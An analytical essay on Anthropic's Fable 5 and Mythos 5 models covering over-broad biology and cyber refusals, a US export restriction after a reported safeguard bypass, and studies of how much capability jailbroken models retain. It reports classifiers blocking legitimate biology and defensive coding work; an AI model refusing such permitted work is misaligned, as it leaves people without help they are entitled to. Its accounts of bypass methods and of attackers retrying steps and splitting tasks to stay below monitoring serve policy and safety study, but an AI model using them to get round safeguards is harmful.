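Anthropic gave up the most usefulness in biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that most of the people affected would be legitimate users. It argued that harmless and dangerous research can look alike. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. Launching with the broad block gave other users Fable 5 sooner but left biologists with Opus 4.8. The blogger thezvi called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad.

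Independent testers measured some of the effect. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects their results:

- Artificial Analysis, which runs a composite of ten tests, found that Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5 on about 8% of tasks.
- The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them.
- Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

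On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. The gap implies that the safeguards stopped Fable 5 from answering more than a third of the questions. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a very large loss in one field can have little effect on an average.

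These refusals also independently support Anthropic's claim that the safeguards trigger consistently in ordinary use, but they do not support any claim about determined attackers.

Anthropic reported a far better refusal figure, with Fable 5 refusing 0.01% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects when reached through the API without extra instructions. But Anthropic ran this test with the hand-over to Opus 4.8 active, so a harmless question that Opus 4.8 answered presumably did not count as a refusal. The test also covered 16 policy areas, many of which have little to do with biology or hacking. The result shows that users seldom go without an answer, but not how often the answer comes from the weaker model.

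Anthropic says that for the August revision of the biology classifier it rewrote the rules on what to block, described harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and give doctors more support with clinical tasks. Biology hand-overs reportedly fell by about 85%, which suggests that most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary, if the new classifier still catches what it should. Anthropic says it checked this, but the published figure covers only the drop in hand-overs. Anthropic still keeps questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design away from Fable 5, and admits that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

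Cybersecurity users had to wait for the next model, Fable 5.1, to get fewer blocks. Anthropic reports that it blocks significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. Over-blocking in this field can make people less safe, because a defender who can't get help with a repair loses time that an attacker may use.

The 30-day retention rule affects even customers who never trigger a classifier. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because doing so would have let Anthropic keep the foundation's secret questions. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns businesses that data kept for safety monitoring could also become visible to governments. Anthropic responded to some of these complaints by adding privacy safeguards for business users with the September release,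 according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists the retention rule and the frequent refusals of harmless science questions among the objections that Anthropic addressed with Opus 5, which is less capable in the areas that Fable 5's safeguards cover.

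## The case for judging the model as if its safeguards had failed

The officials who restricted Fable 5 worried less about what its users could ordinarily do than about what someone could do if the safeguards failed. Nobody in the government seems to have published a full argument for judging the model this way, but its parts appear in Lutnick's letter, a post by David Sacks, and briefings that officials gave reporters on condition of anonymity. Together they make a stronger case than Amazon's finding does alone.

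### What officials said

Lutnick's letter relied on the risk of "diversion", the export-law term for goods reaching someone who was not meant to have them. As Mayer Brown explains, one of the regulations he cited lets the department demand a licence when the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence is unacceptable. Officials don't have to show that anyone has already misused the product. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, argues that the government would still have to justify a ban on all foreign access on "prophylactic grounds", namely that Anthropic's safeguards were insufficient. The two sides disagreed about whether they were.

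Sacks gave the most detailed public justification the day after the order. He no longer ran AI policy at the White House, and he presented his account as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside the government. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner had bypassed the safeguards separating the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and he declined. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious.

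In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, a Politico report by Cai and Haslett (2026), officials described a less definite refusal, in which Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing the model. One White House official said that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". It is unclear what they thought the findings proved, though Fortune reports that officials insisted the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber abilities. The agency's assessment does not appear to be public.

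### From one bypass to the next

The argument starts from the danger of the underlying model, for which officials could cite Anthropic's own statements. The company says Mythos 5's cyber abilities make it "uniquely attractive to malicious actors". On 10 June, the day after the launch, Amodei published an essay that called Mythos the "emblematic example" of the threat frontier models pose to national security, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A senior White House official told Cai and Haslett that colleagues had heard Amodei liken the dangers of his company's technology to a nuclear bomb. The colleagues were baffled that he wouldn't take down a model with a known weakness. Anthropic can hardly defend itself by dismissing Amodei's warnings as fearmongering, as Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, does.

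The safeguards were tested heavily before the launch, but Amazon reported a bypass to the White House two days after it.

Hostile intelligence services and large criminal groups can search for bypasses too. They employ skilled people, can spend months on the work, and would keep what they found secret. Anthropic accepts that it is racing them, since it aims to find and fix major bypasses before malicious actors can use them. Officials couldn't tell how far anyone else had got, so the lack of known harm by 12 June was little reassurance.

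US officials already had reasons to worry about who might get hold of Anthropic's models. Tom's Hardware reports that in April unauthorised people used information from a data breach to access the restricted Mythos model. The White House also claimed that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had received access to Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this claimed access, a couple of weeks before imposing them. Both cases concern Anthropic's access limits, so they aren't evidence of how well its classifiers work, but they do suggest that outsiders wanted the model.

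If all this is right, the mildness of Amazon's result is not very comforting. Researchers who want to demonstrate a weakness have no reason to do damage with it, and by Moussouris's account Amazon's team used code whose flaws it already knew, so the result would have looked minor even if the technique could do much worse. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi relays a version of this argument in which a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, and what matters is that the bear was out.

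He would accept that reasoning in many other situations, but he thinks nothing went wrong here, because Fable 5 was supposed to repair code. Amazon's choice of code is also a problem for the government. If the test would have produced minor results whether or not the technique was dangerous, it can't show that the technique was dangerous either.

### What a narrow bypass implies

The statements from the government's side mix the claim that a bypass is evidence of more to come with the claim that any bypass makes Fable 5 equivalent to Mythos 5. Sacks comes close to claiming equivalence when he writes about operating a cyberweapon. The sources who spoke to Axios made a weaker claim, that Amazon had accessed "portions of" the Mythos model.

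A narrow bypass does not make a safeguarded model equivalent to an unprotected one. A technique that gets Fable 5 to repair code doesn't get it to carry out a break-in. Amodei told officials on 12 June that a specific bypass carried less risk than one that removed all the safeguards. A bypassed model may also perform worse than an unprotected one.

Even so, one bypass can lead to others. The UK AI Security Institute's testers built on their first bypass and made real progress, but they didn't get anything like full access to Mythos 5.

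A narrow bypass should worry officials less if strong safeguards often suffer them too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials initially saw a 20% chance that Fable 5's safeguards were weak, meaning that a capable group could find a universal bypass within a month. Suppose also that weak safeguards have a 95% chance of suffering a narrow bypass in the first week. If strong safeguards have only a 10% chance, news of a narrow bypass in that week should raise the officials' estimate to about 70%. If strong safeguards have a 70% chance, the estimate should rise only to about 25%.

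Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow bypasses, which implies something like the smaller increase. The UK institute had also found a more worrying bypass before the launch, so Amazon's finding should have surprised anyone who knew about that one even less. On this evidence, a narrow bypass is a weak sign that a universal one is near.

But a 25% chance would still be alarming for a model this capable, and so would the 20% that officials started from in the example. The government's best argument therefore doesn't depend much on Amazon. Anthropic itself expects that someone will probably find a universal bypass eventually. If so, releasing Fable 5 may give someone most of Mythos 5's abilities after an unknown delay, until Anthropic notices. An official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, to make sure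 that the government's national security apparatus was "hardened enough". Officials could reasonably want to prepare for the unprotected model before allowing the public version, even if they didn't believe that Amazon had unlocked Mythos 5.

This argument gives too little weight to the delay. Defenders can use the time to repair their systems, and a bypass that Anthropic stops within a week does less harm than permanent access. The argument also applied just as well on 9 June, when Anthropic launched the model. Officials had approved the release, according to a person close to Anthropic cited in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report published by iTnews. If officials accepted the risk at launch, they needed new evidence to reject it three days later, and the main new evidence in public is Amazon's finding.

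### Whether the standard would stop all releases

Anthropic's objection that such withdrawals would halt new releases across the industry depends on how strict the standard is. If every model has narrow bypasses and a single bypass is grounds for withdrawal, no model can stay on sale. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* makes a similar case, comparing the weaknesses of AI models to the flaws that all software has and companies routinely patch.

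One official told Axios that they did not regard other models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. A standard that requires both exceptional ability and a way around the safeguards would have applied to almost no other model on the market in June.

That answer weakens as other developers catch up. Within three months of the order, OpenAI had restricted access to two powerful models of its own, GPT-5.6 and Astra. If Anthropic is right that all safeguards have narrow bypasses, a strict version of the standard would stop each company's public releases once its models became capable enough. Anthropic's objection was exaggerated for the models of June 2026 but could become accurate for later ones.

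In practice, the government was not that strict. According to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, officials wanted assurances that the models "cannot be used to harm the US", which no developer could honestly give for a model this versatile. They lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked one technique and promised to cooperate in future, even though Anthropic still said no model could be made fully resistant to bypasses. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", and he evidently decided the remaining risk was acceptable.

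Some officials may have cared most about how Anthropic responded. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Cai and Haslett that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access "rather than dismissing it as isolated". Sacks likewise wanted the controls to end once the company fixed the problem.

Requiring developers to respond to reported bypasses wouldn't halt the industry if they had enough time and information to act. Anthropic says it had neither. It announced its new classifier 18 days after the order, so withdrawing the model was probably the only way to meet the government's 90-minute deadline. Anthropic could have withdrawn it temporarily while it investigated, and the strongest part of the officials' complaint is that it didn't offer to.

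### Mythos 5 and its vetted users

Officials needed a separate reason to restrict Mythos 5, because its users already had the abilities that a bypass of Fable 5 might expose. Amazon's technique did not change the risk those users posed. thezvi argues that even a real threat from Fable 5 would have been no reason to take down Mythos 5. He concedes that restricting only the public version would have looked very odd, but it would have let the defenders in Project Glasswing keep working. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, also concludes that an order meant to stop attackers hurt defenders.

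The government could reply that Mythos 5 is the more dangerous model to lose, because anyone who obtains it has fewer safeguards to defeat. This is a reasonable concern about Anthropic's vetting and security, and the alleged Chinese access would support it if true. But Lutnick might have addressed it with much less harm to defenders if he had exempted the approved organisations on 12 June instead of two weeks later.

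The order also shut out some of the people who look for bypasses to report them. British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British nationals and companies and was refused, according to a post that thezvi quotes. This cut off the UK AI Security Institute. Hostile groups couldn't attack Fable 5 either while it was offline, but the government gave up outside help in finding weaknesses before the model returned.

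### Acting before the evidence is in

Officials would have had a much stronger case for withdrawal if the technique had also worked on clearly offensive tasks, or had produced an exploit that weaker models couldn't. thezvi proposes testing whether it can produce such an exploit on real, unpatched software. Evidence that a hostile group was already using the technique would have been stronger still. Officials reportedly suspected this, but the public record doesn't show why.

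Officials had good reason not to take Anthropic's word that other models could do the same things, but government testers could have quickly run a useful comparison themselves.

An emergency can still justify withdrawing a model before the checks are finished. Officials can restore the model later, but they can't undo a break-in or recall an exploit that someone has copied. If the checks take two days and an attacker might use the bypass in the meantime, a two-day withdrawal can be sensible even when the bypass is probably harmless. thezvi, who considers Amazon's finding trivial, agrees that the White House must be able to demand a withdrawal for a good reason and should get some deference when it claims an emergency. He also thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down.

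Amodei had proposed a stricter standard in his June essay. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. This power would be too slow for an emergency unless officials could also order a short pause during the assessment.

The emergency argument gets weaker the longer the restriction lasts. Lutnick's restriction applied "until further notice" and kept Fable 5 from the public for more than two weeks, far longer than a basic comparison with other models should take. An order that expired after a few days unless officials produced evidence would have fitted the emergency better, but no such procedure existed. Ten days before the restriction, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, the White House had chosen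 a voluntary system for reviewing models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow that voluntary process, S&P Global reported.

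## The case that the ability is neither unique nor removable

Many security professionals thought officials were worried about the wrong thing. They believed Amazon had got Fable 5 to do an ordinary part of defending software, that other models could do the same, and that no developer could remove the ability without harming defenders. Katie Moussouris made this case most fully. The day after the order, she wrote on X that the researchers had used "Defense Oriented Prompting" (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*) and that the government had accidentally hurt its own side.

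Moussouris sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic may have made the dispute worse by consulting her.

### The open letter

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to lift the restrictions. SC Media reports that the letter is titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" and dated Sunday 14 June.

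Reports differ on the number of signatories, largely because people kept signing. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 on Sunday evening, and Kahn reported about 100 on Monday afternoon. Soon afterwards, SC Media counted 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. Defense One (2026), which dates the letter to Monday, gives "30-plus".

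The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, but "not uniquely good". They doubted that the reported behaviour counted as offensive. They did not oppose all regulation, but wanted it to be based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, and to be no more restrictive than public safety requires. Senator Mark Warner similarly said in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* that controls on frontier models may sometimes be warranted but need clear rules and consistent standards.

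The signatures show how strongly people in the field objected to the order, but they are weak evidence about Amazon's finding. The signatories were asking the government to follow the evidence, but Moussouris wrote in her Luta Security post that the others had not read the paper and were convinced that, "whatever the paper says", it did not justify weakening defence.

### Find, fix and test

Moussouris's technical argument is about a cycle that defenders repeat every day. Suppose a program has room for a name of 64 characters but never checks the name's length. A longer name spills into neighbouring memory, where it may crash the program or, if an attacker chooses the text carefully, let the attacker take control of it. A defender has to find the missing check, add it, and then test the fix by entering a name of 100 characters and confirming that the program rejects it.

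A test that checks whether a repair works may also crash any unpatched copy of the program, so it is useful to attackers too. But a defender who skips the test doesn't know whether the repair works.

A model that repairs this program must in some sense recognise the flaw, or it wouldn't know which line to change. But it may not recognise the flaw as a security problem. A model that adds length checks wherever they are missing would fix the flaw along with many harmless omissions. An attacker could compare the old code with the new, but would still have to work out which changes mattered. A targeted repair with an explanation and a test would reveal much more to the attacker, and Moussouris says defenders need all three.

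She concludes that nobody can remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees, writing that coding models exist to fix bugs and that security flaws are the most important bugs to fix.

Moussouris's conclusion is more convincing about the model than about the service around it. Even with new training methods, it is hard to see how a model could reliably repair flaws that it can't recognise. But a service could provide the repair and withhold the test, or give the test only to vetted users. Moussouris is right that defenders would lose something either way, but she does not show that their loss always outweighs the benefit of blocking. That benefit depends on how much the withheld part would have helped an attacker.

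### Whether attackers can use something else

According to the letter, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi 2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all review code in much the same way. US export controls can stop Anthropic from serving foreigners, but they can't recall a Chinese model that people have already downloaded. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. She argued that the order therefore harmed defenders and did "nothing to impede attackers".

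SC Media reports that Zack Korman, a co-founder of the security company Embroidery, said the letter's claims "contradict each other". If other models are about as good, defenders can switch to them as easily as attackers can, yet the signatories also complained that the government had taken "the best models" away from defenders.

The two claims can both be true if attackers can choose from more models than defenders can. A company may forbid its staff to use Chinese models, while a criminal can use any model. A small difference in quality can also matter a lot to a defender. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program has 20 flaws. Fable 5 would find 18 of them, and a freely available model would find 15 of those 18. If defenders have only the free model, they fix 15, and attackers using the same model find nothing new. But an attacker with a better model may find one of the 3 other flaws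 that Fable 5 would have found.

On this reasoning, losing Fable 5 does the most damage if attackers have, or will soon have, something better than what defenders have left. The letter supposes that the Chinese government probably has private models beyond the published ones.

Most defenders also lost less than the letter implies. Korman points out that few of them could use Mythos 5. They lost Fable 5, whose protections the letter describes as so aggressive that security professionals joked about them on launch day. The signatories cite these protections as evidence that Fable 5 was safe, but the protections also made it less useful for defence.

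The argument from rival models also depends on timing. The security technologist Bruce Schneier assumed that other leading developers were at most a few months behind and open-source models less than a year. He writes in an essay reprinted in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (Schneier, 2026), that a ban could therefore only delay the problem. He adds that a delay might be useful if people used the time to agree on what to do, but he sees no institution able to organise this. Even without an agreement, defenders could use a few months to patch their systems.

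OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, a later open letter, also warns that capable models are spreading around the world and that defenders have a "limited window". If so, that is a good reason to give defenders strong models early, but a weaker reason to give them to everyone at once.

Schneier also says that experts could already get similar results from other models with a good harness, the ordinary software that connects a model to tools and directs its work. He thinks Fable 5's main advance is that it needs less of this support and less skill from the user. This complicates the letter's comparison. The signatories are mostly experts, and may see little new in Fable 5 because they already knew how to get such results. A beginner, including one who wants to break into a system, could gain much more from it.

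### The Wassenaar precedent

Moussouris compares the order to a mistake governments made in 2013 through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement in which some 40 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. That year they added controls related to "intrusion software", roughly software that gets past a computer's protections to take data or change how programs run. Supporters wanted to control spyware such as FinFisher without restricting information about vulnerabilities, but Just Security observed that the wording did not clearly achieve this.

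According to Moussouris, the text accidentally covered incident response and vulnerability disclosure, which means telling others about a flaw so they can deal with it. US official documents largely support her. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) explains that the 2013 controls covered systems for commanding and delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* says the technology control would have covered proofs of concept, meaning code that demonstrates a flaw. Officials and defenders disagreed about much the same kind of code in the Fable 5 case.

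The Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed a rule to apply the controls in the United States and received almost 300 comments, many of which warned of harm to legitimate research. In 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told the industry that the United States would not implement the 2013 controls, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute. US negotiators then returned to Wassenaar to change the text, with Moussouris as one of their technical experts.

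The Wassenaar Arrangement's December 2017 revision exempts technology that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Its *Summary of Changes* (2017) lists the new notes and definitions. DLA Piper (2021) quotes the US definition of disclosure, which includes analysing a vulnerability with someone else as well as reporting it.

Not everyone read the 2013 text as broadly as Moussouris did. A Wassenaar Arrangement slide presentation lists bug bounty reports (reports of flaws for which companies pay a reward) and malware samples as examples of items the text did not control. Her evidence of harm is also mostly prediction. In December 2017, she wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that every member except the United States had already put the controls into national law. That should have produced examples of delayed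 defensive work abroad. In that article and her 2026 posts, she describes delays the rules could have caused but gives no case in which they did.

The dispute also narrowed the controls but did not remove them. In 2021 the bureau introduced controls with a broad exception that lets companies export most of the covered items to most countries without a licence. The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a system without its owner's permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) kept the controls in its final rule. According to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, they still apply to products specially designed to generate, command or deliver intrusion software.

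The precedent therefore supports an exemption for defensive work better than it supports Moussouris's demand that the government lift the controls entirely. But such an exemption would be harder to apply to an AI model. The Wassenaar exemption depends on why people share information, which an exporter can ask about and document, whereas a classifier's only input is a request to repair some code.

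### Criticism of the restored model

Moussouris was only partly satisfied when Fable 5 returned in July. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objected that the new classifier passed coding and debugging requests to Opus 4.8, although defenders do this work every day. She called the new safeguards "friendly fire". Most organisations would never qualify for Mythos 5, she wrote, and those that most needed AI's help would be left more exposed. She also feared that other US developers would adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid a similar order. In the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a munition, browsers shipped with weak encryption that attackers could easily exploit.

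Moussouris is right about the direction of the change, which Anthropic admits, but she gives no figure for its size either. She cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier type of classifier refused too many harmless questions, but Anthropic considered that prototype too impractical to deploy, so the finding is weak evidence about the classifier on Fable 5. She also softened her claim about adversaries, writing in July that the shutdown had "inconvenienced" Chinese model developers without slowing them down, but she offered no measurement of this.

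Moussouris wants developers to drop only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders and drive up computing costs. Anthropic moved towards her position in September by allowing source-code searches on Fable 5.1.

### Known flaws, unknown flaws and complete attacks

If GPT-5.5 or Kimi 2.7 can repair the known flaws in Amazon's test, the behaviour Amazon reported isn't unique. But Fable 5 might be better than either at finding a flaw that experts have missed, or at combining several flaws into a working intrusion. Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking, and that Amazon's technique did not unlock this ability.

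The signatories made a broader claim, which covered Mythos-class models in general and included exploits. Anthropic's Firefox test, in which Mythos 5 wrote working exploits ten times as often as Opus 4.8, is evidence against that claim. Stamos's comments to Axios are also evidence against it. He said that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks, and that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask it for all the security bugs.

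Since the weights are the same, the difference Stamos described must come from the safeguards, so his reassurance holds only while the safeguards work.

The claim that nobody can block the ability without harming defence is also weaker for complete attacks. To fix a flaw in a file, a model has to recognise the flaw and often trigger it, but it doesn't have to move between computers, hide from the owner or steal data. Penetration testers need help with some of these steps, and a developer can vet them and give them access. Blocking the steps for everyone else would still let defenders do most of their work of finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes.

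Undiscovered flaws are a harder case, because a developer can't easily let a model repair known flaws while blocking it from finding new ones. If Fable 5 can find flaws that no other available model would, Moussouris may be right that the ability can't be separated from defence but wrong that attackers can get it elsewhere. Releasing the model would then be safe only if defenders found and patched those flaws before attackers could use them.

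## How much of the model's ability a bypass gives access to

A model can give poor answers even when a bypass gets it to respond. Treating a bypassed Fable 5 as equivalent to Mythos 5, as David Sacks came close to doing, assumes that the model works about as well under a bypass as it does without safeguards. Researchers have tested this assumption on other models, mostly with biology and maths questions.

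### Measuring the loss

The usual method is to give a model the same questions with and without the bypass. Capability loss is the share of the original performance that disappears:

capability loss = (baseline accuracy − accuracy under bypass) ÷ baseline accuracy

The loss is relative to the model's own score without a bypass, whereas uplift is relative to what a person could do with other tools. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly without a bypass and 74% with one, the loss is 6 ÷ 80, or 7.5%.

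Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced the other name for this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They avoided grading dangerous answers because few people can tell whether a model's bomb design would work. Outside researchers also seldom have an unprotected version of the model for comparison. They therefore made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school maths problems, then bypassed the refusals and graded the answers.

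Some of the eight bypasses tested barely reduced accuracy, while the worst cut accuracy in maths by up to 92%. How often a bypass got an answer was a poor guide to the quality of the answers. Some bypasses got Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, to answer in over 99% of cases, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. A few bypasses restored nearly all of the original performance, so the refusal training had evidently left the ability intact and the bypasses themselves caused the losses.

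These figures cover only the questions that the model answered, so they can understate the loss across all questions. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right without a bypass, but under a bypass it answers only 50 and gets 37 right. Its accuracy is then 74% on the questions it answered, a relative loss of 7.5%, and 37% on all 100 questions, a relative loss of about 54%. Accuracy on answered questions matters more to an attacker who can ask again.

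### Stronger models lose less

In May 2026, a month before Anthropic launched Fable 5, its researchers published a broader test, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They tried 28 bypasses on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions on biology and other sciences. Most of the bypasses came from experienced outsiders, including government testers, who had attacked Anthropic's real safeguards. The researchers measured accuracy over all the questions in a set.

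The table gives each model's accuracy without a bypass, then its average accuracy across all the bypasses. It covers the weakest model and the strongest one at maximum thinking effort, which lets the model reason for longer before answering.

| Question set | Haiku 4.5 | Loss | Opus 4.6, maximum effort | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |
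| WMDP Bio (knowledge relevant to biological weapons) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |

The mean loss of ability under a bypass was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6. Weaker models often failed to understand the question, while stronger ones understood and answered it.

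Most of the 7.7% comes from the cloning problems. On the other four sets, Opus 4.6 lost only about 3.5% on average. The cloning result is also the least reliable, because the published scores without a bypass are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests that the set has only 33 questions.

Multiple-choice scores understate the loss because a model can get some answers right by guessing. WMDP questions have four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. If we count only accuracy above that level, the loss on WMDP rises from 33% to 47% for Haiku 4.5 and from 2.3% to 3.2% for Opus 4.6, but the stronger model still loses far less.

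Performance fell more on reasoning than on recall. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP. Zhu and colleagues ranked the benchmarks by how much a model's score improves when it reasons before answering. The improvement was 25 percentage points for GPQA Diamond and 1 for WMDP. They call the pattern suggestive because they had only five benchmarks, which also differ in other ways.

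Nikolić and colleagues had found no advantage for stronger models. They compared three sizes of LLaMA 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and the largest lost about as much ability as the others under most bypasses. Both results may be right. Some of the bypasses in their 2025 study may have garbled the question, removing information that no model could recover. The 2026 study also used much newer models and a different set of bypasses.

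Zhu and colleagues' test also favoured the attacker more. For each bypass, and for the model without one, they tried ten ways of prompting and kept the best score after marking the answers. A real attacker with a dangerous question has no answer key, but could practise on harmless questions first to learn which prompts work well.

In the study, bypasses that added more text generally reduced performance more, so developers might hope that better safeguards would force attackers into more elaborate bypasses that spoil the answers. But the strongest attack, which also got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers, reduced the performance of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by only about 2%.

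Most of the other bypasses no longer defeat those classifiers. The average capability loss is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker faces, because an attacker needs only one bypass that works and will prefer one that does little damage to the model's abilities. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on capability loss when arguing that a model is safe to release. Their conclusion is somewhat easier to trust because it is inconvenient for a company that sells safeguarded models. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication on another developer's models.

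### Comparing the loss with the model's lead

Capability loss is the drop from a model's own score without a bypass, but an attacker can also choose a different model. On GPQA Diamond, the older Opus 4.5 scored 83.3% without a bypass, 9 points below Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. Bypasses lowered Opus 4.6's score by an average of 5 points, more than half of its lead. On the other four sets, Opus 4.6 under a bypass scored up to 5 points below Opus 4.5 without one.

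An attacker who could use Opus 4.5 without restriction would have gained little by bypassing Opus 4.6's safeguards for such questions. That is a large assumption, because Anthropic also protects Opus 4.5 with classifiers. It is fairer to compare Opus 4.6 with the best model whose safeguards the attacker can easily avoid.

When the stronger model is far ahead, losing a little of its ability in a bypass provides very little protection. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 wrote working exploits about ten times as often as Opus 4.8. A bypass of Fable 5 would have to remove about 90% of this ability to leave an attacker no better off than with Opus 4.8. None of the bypasses in the 2026 study caused an average loss close to 90% on Anthropic's strongest models.

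The losses could be larger on tasks at the limit of a model's ability, where any abilities that no other model has would be found. The cloning problems provide only weak evidence of this because there were few questions. Maximum thinking effort raised Opus 4.6's score on them from 75.8% to 97.0% without a bypass, but only from 62.7% to 73.2% with one, which is about half the improvement. Nikolić and colleagues, however, found no greater loss on harder maths problems than on easy ones.

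### Long tasks

A break-in or a laboratory project takes many steps, so a small drop in a model's success rate at each step can cause a much larger drop in its chance of completing the whole task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of them must succeed, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others. A model that succeeds at 98% of steps completes the task about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). At 95% per step, it completes the task about 36% of the time.

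If a bypass reduces a model's performance by a share L at each step, the loss over n steps is 1 − (1 − L)ⁿ, regardless of how good the model was before. A loss of 2.5% per step becomes about 40% over 20 steps. A bypass that barely reduces performance on single questions could therefore make a model much less reliable on long tasks.

Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test on such tasks. They used a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training as a research agent, which worked through open-ended biology problems with tools and delegated parts of the work to other agents. The mean loss across nine bypasses was 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on single questions. Losses from individual bypasses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%.

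This may overstate what a skilled attacker would lose. The researchers had to adapt bypasses made for single questions, and the agent followed some of them only part of the time. They think their strongest attack did poorly because it fit badly with the agent's instructions, not because the model lost ability, and they expect that an attacker would improve the fit. But they also think a real monitor would have flagged the parts of the work where the agent stopped following a bypass, so some of these attempts might have failed completely. AgentHarm, an earlier benchmark of harmful tasks for agents from 2024, found little loss, though Nikolić and colleagues point out that it covered only one bypass.

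The compounding example also leaves out second attempts. If the model notices every failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success, the success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 36% to about 95%. This favours attackers in cybersecurity, where running an exploit often shows at once whether it works. A mistake in a biological protocol may become apparent only after weeks in a laboratory, and the attacker may not know which step went wrong. In both fields, retrying creates more traffic for the developer's monitoring to catch.

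Attackers can also limit the number of steps that need a bypass by doing some of the work themselves, giving some to another model, and asking openly for help with anything harmless. If only 5 of the 20 steps need the bypass, each of those succeeds 95% of the time, and the other 15 always succeed, the attacker completes the task 77% of the time.

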